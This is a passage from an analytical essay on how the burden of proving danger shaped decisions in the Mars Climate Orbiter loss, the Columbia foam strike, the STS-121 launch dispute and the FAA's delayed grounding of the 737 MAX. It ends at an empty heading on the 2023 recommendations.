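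The navigators could not tell how far the thrust figures for these firings were too low. They tracked the craft largely by its Doppler shift, the change in the frequency of a radio signal as its source moves towards or away from the listener. Most of the thrust acted at right angles to the line between the orbiter and Earth, so it did not directly affect the Doppler shift. The navigators could see a small leftover error along that line, but not the larger error at right angles to it.

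A second clue appeared as the craft neared Mars. The navigators calculated its path in three ways: from Doppler data, from distance measurements, and from both together. The calculations from Doppler data alone kept putting the craft closer to the planet than the others did, and nobody found out why.

The navigators did have numbers, but the numbers disagreed and nobody could explain why. This evidence was unfinished, though in some ways stronger than what Thiokol's engineers had on cold O-rings, and finishing it would have been easy. The orbiter's computer calculated the effect of every thruster firing in the correct units and sent the results to Earth. Comparing these with the figures from the ground should have shown the same ratio, 4.45, each time. But the navigators did not learn until long after launch that the craft was sending these data. They had joined the project shortly before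 launch, had attended neither of the main design reviews, and assumed that the orbiter was much like Mars Global Surveyor, an earlier craft they were also flying.

The dates given by NASA's Board show how quickly people could have settled the question. Controllers stopped trying to regain contact on 25 September. The navigators met with the spacecraft engineers on 27 September to discuss the discrepancies, and they had the answer on 29 September.

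Before the loss, the navigators relied on e-mail to raise their concerns about the thruster figures. JPL had a formal procedure, the Incident, Surprise, Anomaly (ISA) report, which tracked a problem until someone resolved it, but nobody filed one. The Board also found that the navigators did not get their concerns across to the project's managers or to Lockheed Martin's operators, and that the operators did not understand the concerns. The navigation group was working on three Mars missions at once, and before arrival the orbiter had only one navigator of its own and the team's leader to explain them.

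### The fifth correction

The mission plan allowed for a fifth course correction if the approach looked unsafe. *Was Danger To Mars Probe Ignored* (SpaceDaily, 1999), based largely on Aviation Week's reporting, recounts the decision not to use it. After the fourth correction, on 15 September, JPL expected to know the altitude to within 10 km, but the estimates were roughly 45 to 75 km below the target and had unusually large errors. The team seriously considered a manoeuvre to raise the approach by 40 km, but managers decided against it on 19 September. An extra manoeuvre might have triggered a protective shutdown just before the craft had to fire its engine, and they did not think a higher altitude was worth that risk when the case for it rested on "shaky navigation data".

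The managers had some grounds for their decision. By then the estimates had settled at 150–180 km, apparently accurate to within 10 km, and the managers thought the craft could survive at 85–98 km. JPL had also been navigating between planets successfully for 30 years. But the safety margin came from the same calculations that the managers were calling shaky. If the data were unreliable, the true altitude might be higher than the estimate or much lower, and only a lower one could destroy the spacecraft.

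The apparent accuracy of 10 km was a poor guide to safety. An anonymous engineer told SpaceDaily that the figure must have come from JPL's record on earlier missions, not from the tracking data. That may be so, but a simpler possibility is that the model fit the tracking data well and was still wrong, because it left out a force that the data could hardly detect.

The extra 40 km would have brought the true altitude to about 97 km, above the Board's limit of 80 km and near the top of the managers' range, so the correction would probably have saved the orbiter, though narrowly.

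Someone raised a fifth correction again shortly before the engine was due to fire, but the commands for going into orbit were already running on board, which left no time to send, carry out and check another manoeuvre. NASA's Board found that the team had never done the analysis and tests for a fifth correction, or set criteria for when to make one. The correction might also have delayed the final orbit, which the orbiter had to reach in time to serve the Polar Lander.

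Accounts differ on why the managers did not make the course correction. NASA's *Lost In Translation* (2009), a case study for the agency's own staff, attributes the decision to a wish to keep to the timeline and states that nobody based it on the risk of the current course. Aviation Week described managers weighing one risk against another. People at a meeting about the correction have recalled an agreement to make it. Whatever the reason, the default was to carry on, and the managers never had to show that the approach was safe.

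### Two explanations

The Board's second report (NASA, 2000) put weak discipline in reporting problems "at the heart" of the navigation failure. Not everyone on the project had embraced the ISA process, and project leaders had not made people feel responsible for telling others about problems. The Board reasoned that if the navigators or the operators had filed a report, the team would have made sure that someone resolved the discrepancy.

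James Oberg, a space writer and former spaceflight engineer, investigated the loss separately for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, using independent experts and unofficial sources within the programme, and blamed the managers' attitude. The resulting article, *Why the Mars probe* (Oberg, 1999), described managers who had become too confident and careless and had missed chances to avoid the loss. According to *Houston, we have a problem* (Oberg, 2000), the managers assumed all was well unless someone could prove otherwise, as NASA's managers had before Challenger, and afterwards blamed the navigators for not documenting their concerns properly. *The dark side of space disaster theories*, Oberg's article in The Space Review, is blunter, saying that the managers refused to respond until the navigators could "prove the probe was off course".

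If Oberg is right, the navigators faced a demand they could not meet with the tracking data they were using, because most of the error was in a direction those data barely showed. However, Oberg does not say who used the words about proof, and the sources were unofficial. The Board questioned the JPL and Lockheed Martin teams directly. Although it was a NASA board, its chairman ran a different NASA centre and it criticised the project's managers harshly, so it does not look like a whitewash.

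ABC News reported a rumour that the head of the navigation team had personally told Thomas Gavin, a senior JPL official, that the craft needed a course change. Gavin replied that this had never happened and that "we would have done something". The head of the navigation team said he was under orders not to talk to the press. Gavin's denial covers only the alleged warning to him, an official above the project, so it doesn't settle what the project's own managers knew.

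The two explanations seem to fit different periods. From April until early September the problem was mostly discussed in e-mails between people who could not solve it, and there is little sign that the managers knew much about it. The Board's account fits those months well, and blaming the navigators for poor paperwork is fair for that period. It is much less fair for the last week, when the managers knew that the estimates had dropped and were discussing what to do, so a missing form can't explain their decision. Their reported reasoning, that the data were too uncertain to justify a change of plan, is close to what Oberg describes, whether or not anyone used the word "prove".

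### A stricter rule or a looser one

The ISA report required staff to justify a concern in writing, but apparently did not require much. Its name covers surprises, and the Board wanted Polar Lander staff to use it for "any issue." A navigator could presumably have filed one in April without knowing the cause. The form's requirements did not keep the concern from being reported, because nobody tried to file one. But somebody would have had to close a report, whereas an e-mail could go unanswered.

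A stricter rule, requiring a report for every unexplained discrepancy, would have helped most in April, leaving five months for a job that took two days once the right people met. But a rule is of little use to people who don't know about it, and the Board found that some of the team did not recognise what the ISA was for. If managers come to treat whatever is not on a form as unimportant, they will also overlook the concerns of anyone too busy or too unsure to fill one in. And an overstretched team may have many small discrepancies to report, most of them harmless. Nobody has counted how often navigators on other missions saw similar oddities that came to nothing, and the loss of one spacecraft is not enough evidence to tell whether written requirements screen out correct concerns in general.

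Under a looser rule, managers would act on a worry however it reached them. This might have worked in April if one of the e-mails had reached somebody who knew that the orbiter was sending its own figures. NASA's Board called for discipline in reporting, but also for open meetings where anyone could speak and "no filtering of concerns". The two are compatible if whoever receives a worried e-mail has to open the report. The problem would then be tracked without a lone navigator having to do the paperwork. Punishing people for undocumented worries would probably backfire. Within weeks of the loss, the Board saw members of the Polar Lander team becoming defensive with one another and failing to pass concerns upwards.

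Neither rule would have made much difference in the final week, when the managers had heard about the low estimates and had to decide how to respond. For that, the project needed criteria set in advance. It could have decided before launch to raise the approach whenever the estimates fell a certain distance below the target or the three calculations disagreed by more than a certain amount. The navigators would then have needed only to report the disagreement, not explain it.

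## The Columbia foam strike, 2003

Unlike the Mars navigators, the engineers who worried about the space shuttle Columbia in January 2003 needed evidence that NASA did not yet have, a picture of the shuttle's left wing taken while it was in orbit. They and their colleagues asked for one three times and never got one.

Columbia left Florida on 16 January with seven astronauts for a 16-day science mission. A piece of insulating foam about two feet long broke off the external fuel tank 81.7 seconds after launch and hit one of the orbiter's wings. It came from the bipod ramp, a wedge of foam that workers shaped by hand around a fitting between the tank and the orbiter. The orbiter was protected from heat mainly by tiles, which covered most of its underside, and by panels of a tougher material, reinforced carbon-carbon (RCC), which covered the front edges of its wings. According to the Columbia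 Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the foam breached the RCC near panel 8. During re-entry on 1 February, superheated air entered through the breach and melted the wing's aluminium structure. The orbiter broke up 16 minutes before it was due to land, killing everyone aboard.

Engineers who routinely review launch film noticed the strike the day after launch. Three cameras could have captured part of it, but one had lost track of the shuttle, another was out of focus because of a badly maintained lens, and the third showed only the top of the wing. The engineers had never seen such a large piece of foam hit the orbiter so late in the climb, and they could not tell what damage it had done. The US military could photograph spacecraft in orbit with classified equipment far better than NASA's, so the engineers wanted NASA to ask for its help.

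### Three requests

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Initial Foam Strike Identification* follows the three requests day by day.

Bob Page, who chaired the film group, made the first request for pictures on 17 January. He approached Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager with a Top Secret clearance who knew how to ask the military for them. Hale agreed to look into it but did not call a Defense Department representative until the morning of 22 January.

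The second came on 21 January from Bob White, a manager at United Space Alliance, the main contractor for shuttle operations. Some of his staff belonged to the Debris Assessment Team, the NASA and contractor engineers analysing the strike. White asked Lambert Austin, a senior NASA manager, what it would take to get pictures. Austin put the question to a military liaison office but stressed that he was only gathering information.

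Later that day the team asked its co-chair, Rodney Rocha, NASA's chief engineer for the heat protection system, to make a request of his own. NASA's *Columbia's Last Mission* reprints his e-mail to Paul Shack, a manager in the engineering directorate. Rocha warned that without better pictures the answers might range from acceptable to horrible, and asked, "Can we petition (beg) for outside agency assistance?" Because he wrote to his own department and not to the managers running the flight, those managers later saw the request as something engineers would like rather than something the mission needed.

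All three requests ended on 22 January. Austin told Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team in charge of the flight, about his and Hale's calls. Ham asked several senior people whether anyone had a "requirement" for pictures, and none knew of one, but she did not ask the Debris Assessment Team. At 8.30 a.m., within 90 minutes of asking the military for help, NASA told it that help was no longer needed. Shack then forwarded word that the shuttle programme was not seeking outside pictures. Rocha's team took this as a refusal of its own request, although the managers had mainly been reacting to Hale's and Austin's calls. Ham has said publicly that she did not know the team wanted pictures.

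### A "mandatory need"

A manager at United Space Alliance told Pam Madera, the team's other co-chair, that NASA would seek pictures only if there was a "mandatory need". When the team discussed this on the afternoon of 22 January, the engineers thought the need was obvious but concluded that they could not call it mandatory. When investigators later asked what "mandatory need" meant, most of the engineers shrugged.

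After the meeting Rocha drafted an e-mail calling the decision "wrong (and bordering on irresponsible)". He wrote that severe damage in the wrong place could present "potentially grave hazards", and cited the NASA posters reading "If it's not safe, say so". He printed the message and showed it to a colleague, but never sent it. He later explained that he had not wanted to bypass the chain of command.

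The Board counted eight missed opportunities to find the damage, in addition to the three requests.

| Date | Opportunity | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 19 January | Rocha asked a manager by e-mail whether the crew would inspect the wing | He got no answer |
| 21 January | Austin mentioned the crew's film of the fuel tank at a management meeting | Nobody asked the astronaut David Brown for the rest of his footage |
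| 21 January | A speaker raised the strike at a meeting of NASA and the national imagery agency | Nobody acted on it |
| 22 January | Hale asked the military to start planning | NASA cancelled |
| 22 January (counted as two) | A headquarters manager raised the idea of pictures with two safety officials | One had heard that the strike was within past experience, and the other, NASA's safety chief, deferred to the shuttle managers |
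| 23 January | Barbara Conte of the mission operations directorate offered to pursue the request | Rocha declined, thinking managers would not agree without definitive data |
| 29 January | Headquarters accepted a military offer of pictures, at low priority | The military took none |

In a case study on Rocha, NASA (2013) asked whether the team should have filed a "chit", a formal request that would have forced an official reply. A chit might have helped for the same reason that a formal report might have helped the Mars navigators. But it would have gone to managers who were already asking for a mandatory need.

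### Crater

Over the first weekend of the flight, a Boeing engineer used a program called Crater to estimate how deep the foam could have dug into the tiles. Crater's developers had calibrated it on tests with pieces of foam, ice and metal of about three cubic inches. NASA normally used it to judge whether small debris, usually ice, would threaten the orbiter during launch, and nobody had used it during a flight before. The team thought the piece from Columbia's tank might be as large as 1,920 cubic inches, 640 times the size of the test pieces. The Board later put the ratio at about 400. The engineer had used Crater only twice, and nobody asked for help from the more experienced Boeing group in California that had previously done this work. Charles Camarda, a former astronaut, later compared Crater with the models NASA used for the heat shield of its Orion capsule.

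Crater predicted damage deeper than the thickness of the tile, which would leave the aluminium underneath exposed during re-entry. The team discounted this result because Crater had overestimated the depth of damage in small-scale tests and did not account for the denser, stronger layer at the bottom of each tile. Both points were true, but the team had no test showing that either still held for a piece of foam hundreds of times larger than the test debris.

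The team treated the wing's front edge in much the same way. A similar formula, calibrated on ice in 1984, predicted that debris would penetrate an RCC panel if it struck at more than 15 degrees. In one of the team's scenarios, the foam hit a panel at 21 degrees. The engineers reasoned that the foam would not go through because it is less dense than ice. Some were uncomfortable with this, but nobody analyzed the panels further.

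Both calculations indicated danger, but the team overruled them using engineering judgement, so Columbia doesn't fit neatly as an example of numbers outweighing experience. The strike was so far outside the range of the tests that neither Crater's result nor the reasons for dismissing it were very reliable. The team needed pictures to find out how bad the damage was.

Slides that NASA produced after the accident suggest that a basic calculation would have been more useful than Crater. Dividing the foam's momentum by the time it took to stop gives a peak force of thousands of pounds, more than an RCC panel could tolerate. The slides used values from the accident investigation, but the team could probably have got a similar answer because its early estimates of the foam's size and speed were accurate.

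### How the warnings got lost

At 7 a.m. on 24 January, the team's contractors presented its findings to Don McCormack, who managed the engineering support room for the flight. So many engineers came that some stood in the hallway. The presenters stressed that they were unsure where the foam had hit and that they were using Crater far outside its test data, but they concluded that their analysis did not show a danger to the flight.

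Edward Tufte, who had criticised the Challenger engineers' charts, analysed one of the slides from this briefing, and the Board printed his comments. The slide was titled "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration". Tufte pointed out that the title referred to the choice of test models, though most readers would take it as reassurance about the tiles. The slide had eleven short sentences at six levels of importance, and the words "significant" and "significantly" appeared five times with very different meanings. The 640-fold difference in size appeared only in the last line, as "1920cu in vs 3 cu in for test". Tufte suggested retitling the slide "Review of Test Data Indicates Irrelevance of Two Models".

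Tufte's criticism of the slide is fair, but the slide explains only part of what happened. Its reassuring title matched the team's conclusion, and McCormack did not show the charts at the Mission Management Team's meeting an hour later. He cut the 40-minute briefing to about three minutes. He said there was "a lot of uncertainty" about the size of the debris, where it had hit and at what angle. But he described Crater as the official evaluation tool and left out that it was being used on a piece hundreds of times too large. Ham asked whether the absence of burn-through meant there would be no catastrophic damage, only tiles to replace. McCormack agreed, and nobody asked a technical question.

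According to the log entry made after the meeting, there appeared to be no safety-of-flight issue. The official minutes contained no reference to the strike. The night before the briefing, a flight director had already e-mailed Columbia's commander and pilot that there was "absolutely no concern for entry", in case a reporter asked about the foam.

### Images to show danger, danger to get images

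The engineers could not estimate the damage without knowing where the foam had struck, and they needed pictures to find that out. But to get the pictures they had to show that the damage was probably serious. On 22 January a senior manager's deputy advised waiting for the results of the analysis before asking for images. The Board described the engineers as "having to prove that the situation was unsafe", the reverse of the usual requirement.

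Boisjoly and his colleagues had faced a similar demand before Challenger's launch, but they were asking NASA to postpone a flight, while Rocha's team was asking only for information. Taking pictures would have meant turning the orbiter and interrupting some experiments, so a reasonable suspicion should have justified it. The default also worked against the engineers in a different way, since without intervention Columbia would land on schedule with whatever damage it had.

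By the end of the flight, the engineers were less worried than Rocha's unsent e-mail suggests. Rocha felt more comfortable with the analysis after speaking to two Boeing specialists on 26 January. The next day, when a manager asked, he and several other engineers all agreed that there was no safety-of-flight issue, although most still wanted pictures. They focused mainly on the tiles and the landing-gear door, not the RCC panel that the foam had broken, although Rocha had listed the RCC panels among the most critical places in an e-mail on 22 January. The engineers were right about the size of the strike and the need for images, but they did not predict the accident.

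### Why the managers were not alarmed

Debris had damaged the orbiter on every shuttle flight, and most flights had shed foam. The original design rules forbade this, but NASA had come to treat the damage as something to repair between flights. This was another case of the normalisation of deviance seen with Challenger's O-rings. Calvin Schomburg, a tile specialist the managers trusted, wrote on 22 January that a similarly large piece had hit the orbiter two or three times before and left a gouge up to an inch deep. He expected nothing worse this time, but acknowledged in the same message that a big enough piece in the wrong place could destroy the shuttle.

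This was a reasonable starting point, since foam had never caused a fatal accident in 112 flights. But the record also included a near miss in 1988, when debris from a booster knocked a tile off the orbiter Atlantis. Its commander thought a thick aluminium plate at that spot might have prevented a burn-through. On that flight, Mission Control had the crew inspect the damage with a camera on the robotic arm. Columbia was not carrying an arm in 2003, but its crew could have gone outside to look.

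The managers also relied on NASA's decision to keep flying after October 2002, when foam from the same ramp had hit one of Atlantis's boosters. NASA had made that decision partly on the argument that foam had never endangered a flight. Its safety office estimated a 99 per cent probability that foam would not come off the same area again. The Board called the calculation a sleight of hand. The calculation left out three earlier losses and gave equal weight to the ramp on the other side of the tank, which had never been seen to shed foam. The Board counted seven losses in the 72 flights with pictures good enough to tell, or about 10 per cent. Ham herself called the argument for flying "lousy" in an e-mail on 21 January. She was thinking mainly of the next launch, which NASA would have to delay if the argument failed.

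Columbia's managers required the engineers to demonstrate a mandatory need, but they did not require a calculation to support Schomburg's view that the foam was harmless. Schomburg was not an expert on RCC, and nobody asked how far his expertise went. The managers were also relying on an expert's intuition, one that agreed with what they already believed.

Many people also thought pictures would be useless because nothing could be done about any damage. Ham told the Mission Management Team on 21 January that "there is not much we can do about it", and Schomburg told Rocha much the same. Ham and others doubted the pictures would be sharp enough, but nobody in the flight's chain of command had the clearance to know what the military's cameras could do.

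### Could NASA have saved the crew?

After the accident, the Board asked NASA to work out what it could have done if it had known about the damage. NASA assumed that managers would ask for pictures by the third day of the flight, that these would be inconclusive, and that a spacewalk on the fifth day would reveal the hole.

The crew's air would have been the main limit on a rescue. Lithium hydroxide canisters removed the carbon dioxide the astronauts exhaled, and would have lasted until 15 February if the crew had rested and worked less. Atlantis was being prepared for a launch on 1 March, but with three shifts working around the clock, it could have been ready by 10 February without skipping any necessary tests. That would have left five days for a crew of four to reach Columbia and bring its astronauts across by spacewalk. The weather would have allowed a launch, but Atlantis would have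 flown with the same kind of foam on its tank. NASA judged the rescue challenging but feasible, provided nothing went wrong.

The alternative was a repair in orbit. Astronauts would have packed the hole with metal scavenged from the cabin and held it in place with a bag of frozen water. NASA rated this "high risk" because it could not confirm that the patch would survive re-entry.

The managers were wrong to assume that nothing could be done. The Board concluded that a rescue was conceivable if managers had established the damage before the seventh day, 22 January. Page's request on 17 January was early enough. Rocha sent his late on the afternoon of the 21st, when the best chance had probably passed and any rescue would have used some of the five spare days. The images alone might not have saved the crew. NASA assumed that the first pictures would be inconclusive, so someone would have had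 to take them seriously enough to order a spacewalk.

### A right to dissent

The Board recommended an independent engineering authority that would be responsible for the shuttle's technical requirements and have sole power to waive them. It would be funded directly by NASA headquarters and have no responsibility for cost or schedule. NASA set up such an authority in its chief engineer's office. A task group that reviewed the reforms, quoted by SpaceRef, found that this took technical requirements out of the shuttle managers' direct control.

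NASA also created a formal route for disagreement. Its *Formal Dissent and Technical Authority* (2023) describes technical authorities for engineering, safety, and health, who guide a dissent through the system. A formal dissent is a substantive disagreement with a decision that someone judges to be against NASA's best interests and important enough for higher managers to review. It can go up to the Administrator, who heads the agency. Until 2020 NASA called it a "Dissenting Opinion".

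This process also requires dissenters to justify their concerns, though the requirement is fairly mild. According to NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process*, a dissent must rest on "a sound rationale" and not on "unyielding opposition", and the person must ask for it to go on record. It does not have to include a measurement. Rocha's unsent e-mail would probably have qualified, since he explained what could go wrong, where, and why the analysis could not rule it out. The process would also have allowed him to go over his manager's head, though he would still have had to decide to do so.

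NASA Watch quotes seven members of the task group involved in the reforms, who wrote that "Opinion, no matter how well informed, cannot replace objective evidence". They also wrote that models cannot substitute for engineering judgement and conscience. The Columbia team had a model it did not believe and no evidence to replace it, so the managers could not have used either rule to decide what to do.

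### Two no-go votes

An early test of the new openness came in 2006, before the shuttle flight STS-121. In July 2005, on the first mission after the accident, the tank had shed another large piece of foam, weighing about a pound. NASA removed the part of the tank that foam came from, but engineers were still worried about the ice/frost ramps, pieces of foam that cover 37 metal fittings on the tank. The largest piece known to have come off one of these ramps weighed 0.09 pounds. According to computer models, pieces of up to 0.2 pounds could break away and, in the worst case, cause catastrophic damage. Engineers rated the risk "probable/catastrophic", meaning they would expect a disaster at some point in about 100 flights.

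At the readiness review that ended on 17 June, safety chief Bryan O'Connor and chief engineer Chris Scolese both recorded that they were "no-go". O'Connor, who had deferred to the shuttle managers over pictures of Columbia, told reporters, "I was no go. Period" (Harwood, 2006, *Officials tell reporters about 'no-go' shuttle launch votes*). But he and Scolese also wrote by hand on the flight certificate that they did not object to the launch, because they saw a threat to the orbiter but not to the crew. O'Connor did not appeal because Michael Griffin, the Administrator who would have heard the appeal, was already in the room.

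Griffin explained his decision in NASA's *STS-121 Post Flight Readiness Review Briefing* (2006). He said that 114 flights with these ramps had not produced a disaster, and that models predicting worse damage than the flights had shown were probably too conservative. If foam did damage the orbiter, the crew could inspect it, shelter on the International Space Station and wait for Atlantis or a Russian capsule. He accepted that another major accident would end the shuttle programme. He responded to the objections by saying "Advisors advise", and the decision was his. Two days later, in a joint statement published by NASA (2006), O'Connor and Scolese repeated that they would rather redesign the ramps first, but wrote that the agency was accepting the risk "with its eyes wide open".

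Griffin's use of flight history was uncomfortably close to the argument that Ham had called lousy. This time the models also supported the objectors, so their concern was quantified. The main difference from 2003 was that the person making the decision had heard the objections in full and had a plan to rescue the crew if the objectors proved right.

Discovery launched on 4 July 2006 and returned safely. Its return is weak evidence about who was right, because any single flight was very likely to go well even if the engineers' rating was correct.

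## The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX, 2019

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months. In March 2019, after the second crash, an engineer at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, calculated in a draft analysis that the risk of another crash was more than 13 times the agency's guideline. Boisjoly and Rocha had no such calculation to support their concerns. The draft was unfinished, and the FAA let the aircraft fly for three days after the second crash while it waited for better flight data. The agency had also kept the MAX flying after the first crash, that time with a completed risk analysis.

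### MCAS and the Lion Air crash

The 737 MAX was a new version of a 1960s airliner, with larger engines that made it unstable in some situations. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the nose pointed too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS pushed it down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

In a summary of its review, the FAA (2020) described several flaws in this design. MCAS relied on a single sensor, so one wrong reading could set it off. Pilots could counter the movement with a switch, but five seconds after they released it the software pushed the nose down again. Each push moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount, whatever its position, so after several pushes the pilots could no longer hold the nose up with the control column alone.

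On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people aboard. A repair shop had miscalibrated the aircraft's replacement sensor, and MCAS activated more than 20 times. Most MAX pilots had never heard of MCAS, because the FAA had agreed to Boeing's request to leave it out of the flight manual. The crew on the aircraft's previous flight had encountered the same fault, switched off the motor that moves the stabiliser, and landed safely.

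### From a fault to a number of crashes

The FAA has a method, the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM), for estimating how many accidents to expect from a known fault. In outline, engineers estimate how many times the fault will occur over the fleet's remaining life and multiply that by the share of occurrences that will end in a crash. They then multiply by the number of people killed in each crash to get the expected deaths.

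The FAA completed a TARAM analysis of MCAS on 3 December 2018. The fullest account is in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The analysis covered a fleet of 4,800 aircraft over about 30 years. It assumed that one crew in 100 would fail to respond correctly when MCAS activated by mistake, and that each crash would kill everyone aboard and five bystanders for every 100 occupants. The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA’s faulty 737 MAX risk assessment* reports that the analysis predicted 15.4 fatal crashes and 2,921 deaths unless Boeing fixed the software, and gives the method's threshold for action as 0.02.

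The decimal point makes the estimate look more precise than it was. If one crew in 100 failed, 15.4 crashes imply about 1,540 false activations over the life of the fleet. With one failure in ten, the estimate would have been 154 crashes.

The FAA had little evidence for its one-in-100 estimate. Only two crews were known to have faced the fault on a real flight, and one of them had crashed. AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019) reports that the FAA expected 99 of every 100 crews to react within ten seconds. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took longer than that in a simulator and described the result as catastrophic. The House committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about this test.

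### Why the MAX kept flying

Before it finished the analysis, the FAA issued an emergency directive on 7 November telling pilots to follow the existing procedure for a stabiliser that moves on its own. Boeing was redesigning MCAS, and the FAA expected the new software by July 2019. The agency was relying on pilots to manage the fault until then. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told the House committee that pilots were part of the system and that the FAA depended on them "to do certain things".

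A rough calculation suggests why the December figure could have seemed tolerable. If the 15.4 crashes were spread evenly over 4,800 aircraft flying for 30 years, there would be about one crash per 9,400 aircraft-years. The MAX fleet then had fewer than 400 aircraft, so at that rate it would have had a crash roughly once in 24 years, and the chance of one before July would have been only a few per cent. Anyone who accepted the one-in-100 assumption could regard the next few months as fairly safe.

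The second crash came 97 days after the FAA completed its analysis. By the same rough calculation, the chance of a crash that soon was about 1 per cent, so the FAA is much more likely to have underestimated the risk than to have been unlucky.

The directive may have made the assumption about pilots less realistic. The FAA removed the only mention of MCAS from its draft, on the grounds that an unfamiliar name might confuse pilots in an emergency. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force and a specialist in how people work with machines, told the committee that this left pilots without a clear idea of what the software did. She also said that a bad sensor would set off different warnings from an ordinary runaway stabiliser, which would slow pilots' diagnosis.

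A review board in Seattle received the analysis on 11 December, but it is unclear how far up the agency it went. Bahrami knew of the method but was not familiar with the details of this result. The FAA would not tell the committee who else had known. On 14 February 2019, FAA officials, including Bahrami, described the Lion Air crash to two members of Congress as a "one-off".

### Four days in March

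On Sunday 10 March, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people aboard. Ground receivers had picked up some of the data the aircraft broadcast, including its altitude and speed.

On Monday the FAA told other regulators that people were comparing the crash to Lion Air's, but that it had no data to support a conclusion. The same day it received more data on the flight, collected by satellite. Someone at the agency also opened and printed a February draft review of MCAS that had found no breach of the rules by Boeing.

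By Tuesday regulators in ten countries, including China, Britain, France and Australia, had grounded the MAX, and airlines in several others had stopped flying it. US airlines had 74 of the world's 387 MAX aircraft. At 6.10 p.m. that day Daniel Elwell, the FAA's acting head, said the agency's review of the data "provides no basis to order grounding the aircraft". He added that no foreign regulator had provided data that would warrant action.

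Individual engineers in the FAA's Seattle office recommended grounding the MAX during the accident investigation because of "what they perceived as similarities between the accidents", NBC San Diego reports. The Department of Transportation's inspector general, which audits the FAA, later found this by reviewing the agency's e-mails and interviewing its officials. One engineer made a preliminary estimate that the risk of another accident was more than 13 times the FAA's guideline. An FAA official said the estimate suggested "a 25% chance of an accident in 60 days" if nothing changed.

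The estimate did not reach the people who decided. Airliner Watch (2023) quotes the inspector general's finding that the document "was not completed" and did not go through managerial review, because the engineer lacked detailed flight data. *U.S. engineers recommended grounding Boeing 737 MAX soon after second crash* (Shepardson, 2023) reports that officials at both the Washington headquarters and the Seattle certification office chose not to ground the aircraft.

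On Wednesday morning, Boeing staff held an urgent call with Bahrami. They showed him the overlaid traces of the two flights and explained how alike they were. They also told him that searchers at the crash site had found a flap actuator, the device that moves one of the wing flaps, in the retracted position. MCAS works only when the flaps are retracted. Bahrami recalled that he then walked to Elwell's office and said, "we need to ground the fleet". The FAA did so at 3 p.m.

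### An unfinished number

The Seattle engineer had a figure in the FAA's own terms, and it was far over the limit. Under the FAA's procedure, only a completed and reviewed analysis counted, so this was not yet a formal number. The December analysis had met that standard, though its central assumption was little more than a guess.

| | December 2018 | March 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Result | 15.4 crashes over the life of the fleet | More than 13 times the guideline, or a 25% chance of a crash in 60 days |
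| Weak point | No good evidence that 99 crews in 100 would cope | No detailed flight data from the second crash |
| Status | Complete, and presented to a review board | Draft, never reviewed by managers |
| FAA's course | Keep flying while Boeing redesigned MCAS | Keep flying until better data came |

An estimate with a wide margin of error can still be good enough for a decision. The engineer did not need to know whether the risk was 8 or 20 times the guideline, since either was too high. The MAX would have met the guideline only if the draft had overstated the risk by a factor of at least 13. Errors of that size do happen in early risk estimates, and the December analysis may have understated the risk by as much. Still, the draft being unfinished was a reason to ask which errors were likely and how large they could be, not to treat the risk as unknown.

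The engineer's figure also agrees with a much cruder calculation. The MAX had been carrying passengers for about 22 months and had crashed twice, or once every 11 months. At that rate, the chance of a crash in any 60 days is about one in six, and the risk in March was probably higher because the fleet had been growing quickly. This calculation counts both crashes against the aircraft, which FAA officials were not yet willing to do. But two fatal crashes in a new airliner's first two years are unusual enough to justify suspicion even before investigators have read the flight recorders.

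A preference for complete data favours continuing to fly, because the FAA needed a finding to ground the fleet but none to let it fly on Tuesday. An instruction to wait for better data is therefore a decision to keep flying in the meantime, even if it sounds neutral. Evidence about a crash also arrives gradually, so the demand for complete data has the most effect in the first days, when the danger may be greatest. In this case, the demand also kept the engineer's estimate out of the discussion, because the engineer could not finish it without the flight data, and once the data arrived the FAA no longer needed an estimate.

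Bahrami was persuaded on Wednesday by a close resemblance between two flights, and by a piece of wreckage consistent with it, rather than by a risk calculation. The Seattle engineers had also argued from resemblance, but with less evidence.

By the engineer's estimate, waiting added little risk. A 25 per cent chance of a crash in 60 days is about 1.4 per cent in three days for the whole fleet, if the estimate referred to the whole fleet, and about a fifth of that for US airlines' aircraft. Some passengers would think even that far too high, but a crash was unlikely enough that its absence between Sunday and Wednesday is almost no evidence of whether the FAA was right to wait. On Tuesday evening, Elwell could not know that the wait would end the next day. If the satellite data had been useless, the FAA might have kept waiting for the flight recorder, and the total risk would have grown every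 day.

### The FAA's defence

FAA officials told the inspector general that they had wanted more detailed data to make an informed decision, and e-mails from those days supported their account, according to a passage quoted in AVweb's *DOT’s Third FAA Review Suggests ‘Lessons Learned’ From 737 Max*. The FAA received preliminary flight data on 11 March and began work on it at once, but the raw data were not detailed enough to compare with the fuller record from the Lion Air crash. Officials were also receiving information about the aircraft's configuration when it crashed, which suggested that MCAS might not be to blame.

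The strongest part of the defence is that the early evidence did not all favour grounding the fleet. If a bomb or a crew error had caused the second crash, grounding would have been a false alarm. The FAA's officials could also reasonably argue that foreign regulators had acted without any better data than their own. The officials changed their minds within hours of seeing the clearer traces, a chance the managers of Columbia's flight never had.

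But the defence mostly concerns whether MCAS had caused the second crash, and the FAA had to decide, before anyone knew the answer, whether the aircraft should fly. Doubt about the cause lowers the estimated risk but does not remove it. If officials had thought there was only a 50% chance that the crashes were related, and had halved the engineer's figure, the result would still have been more than six times the guideline.

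The FAA's rules did not force it to wait either. In its own account of its safety process, the agency stresses that experts and managers may skip steps in unusual circumstances, so that safety, "not rigid procedures", drives its actions. Requiring detailed data was therefore a habit of an organisation that described itself as data-driven, and its leaders could have set that requirement aside on Monday.

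### The recommendations of 2023

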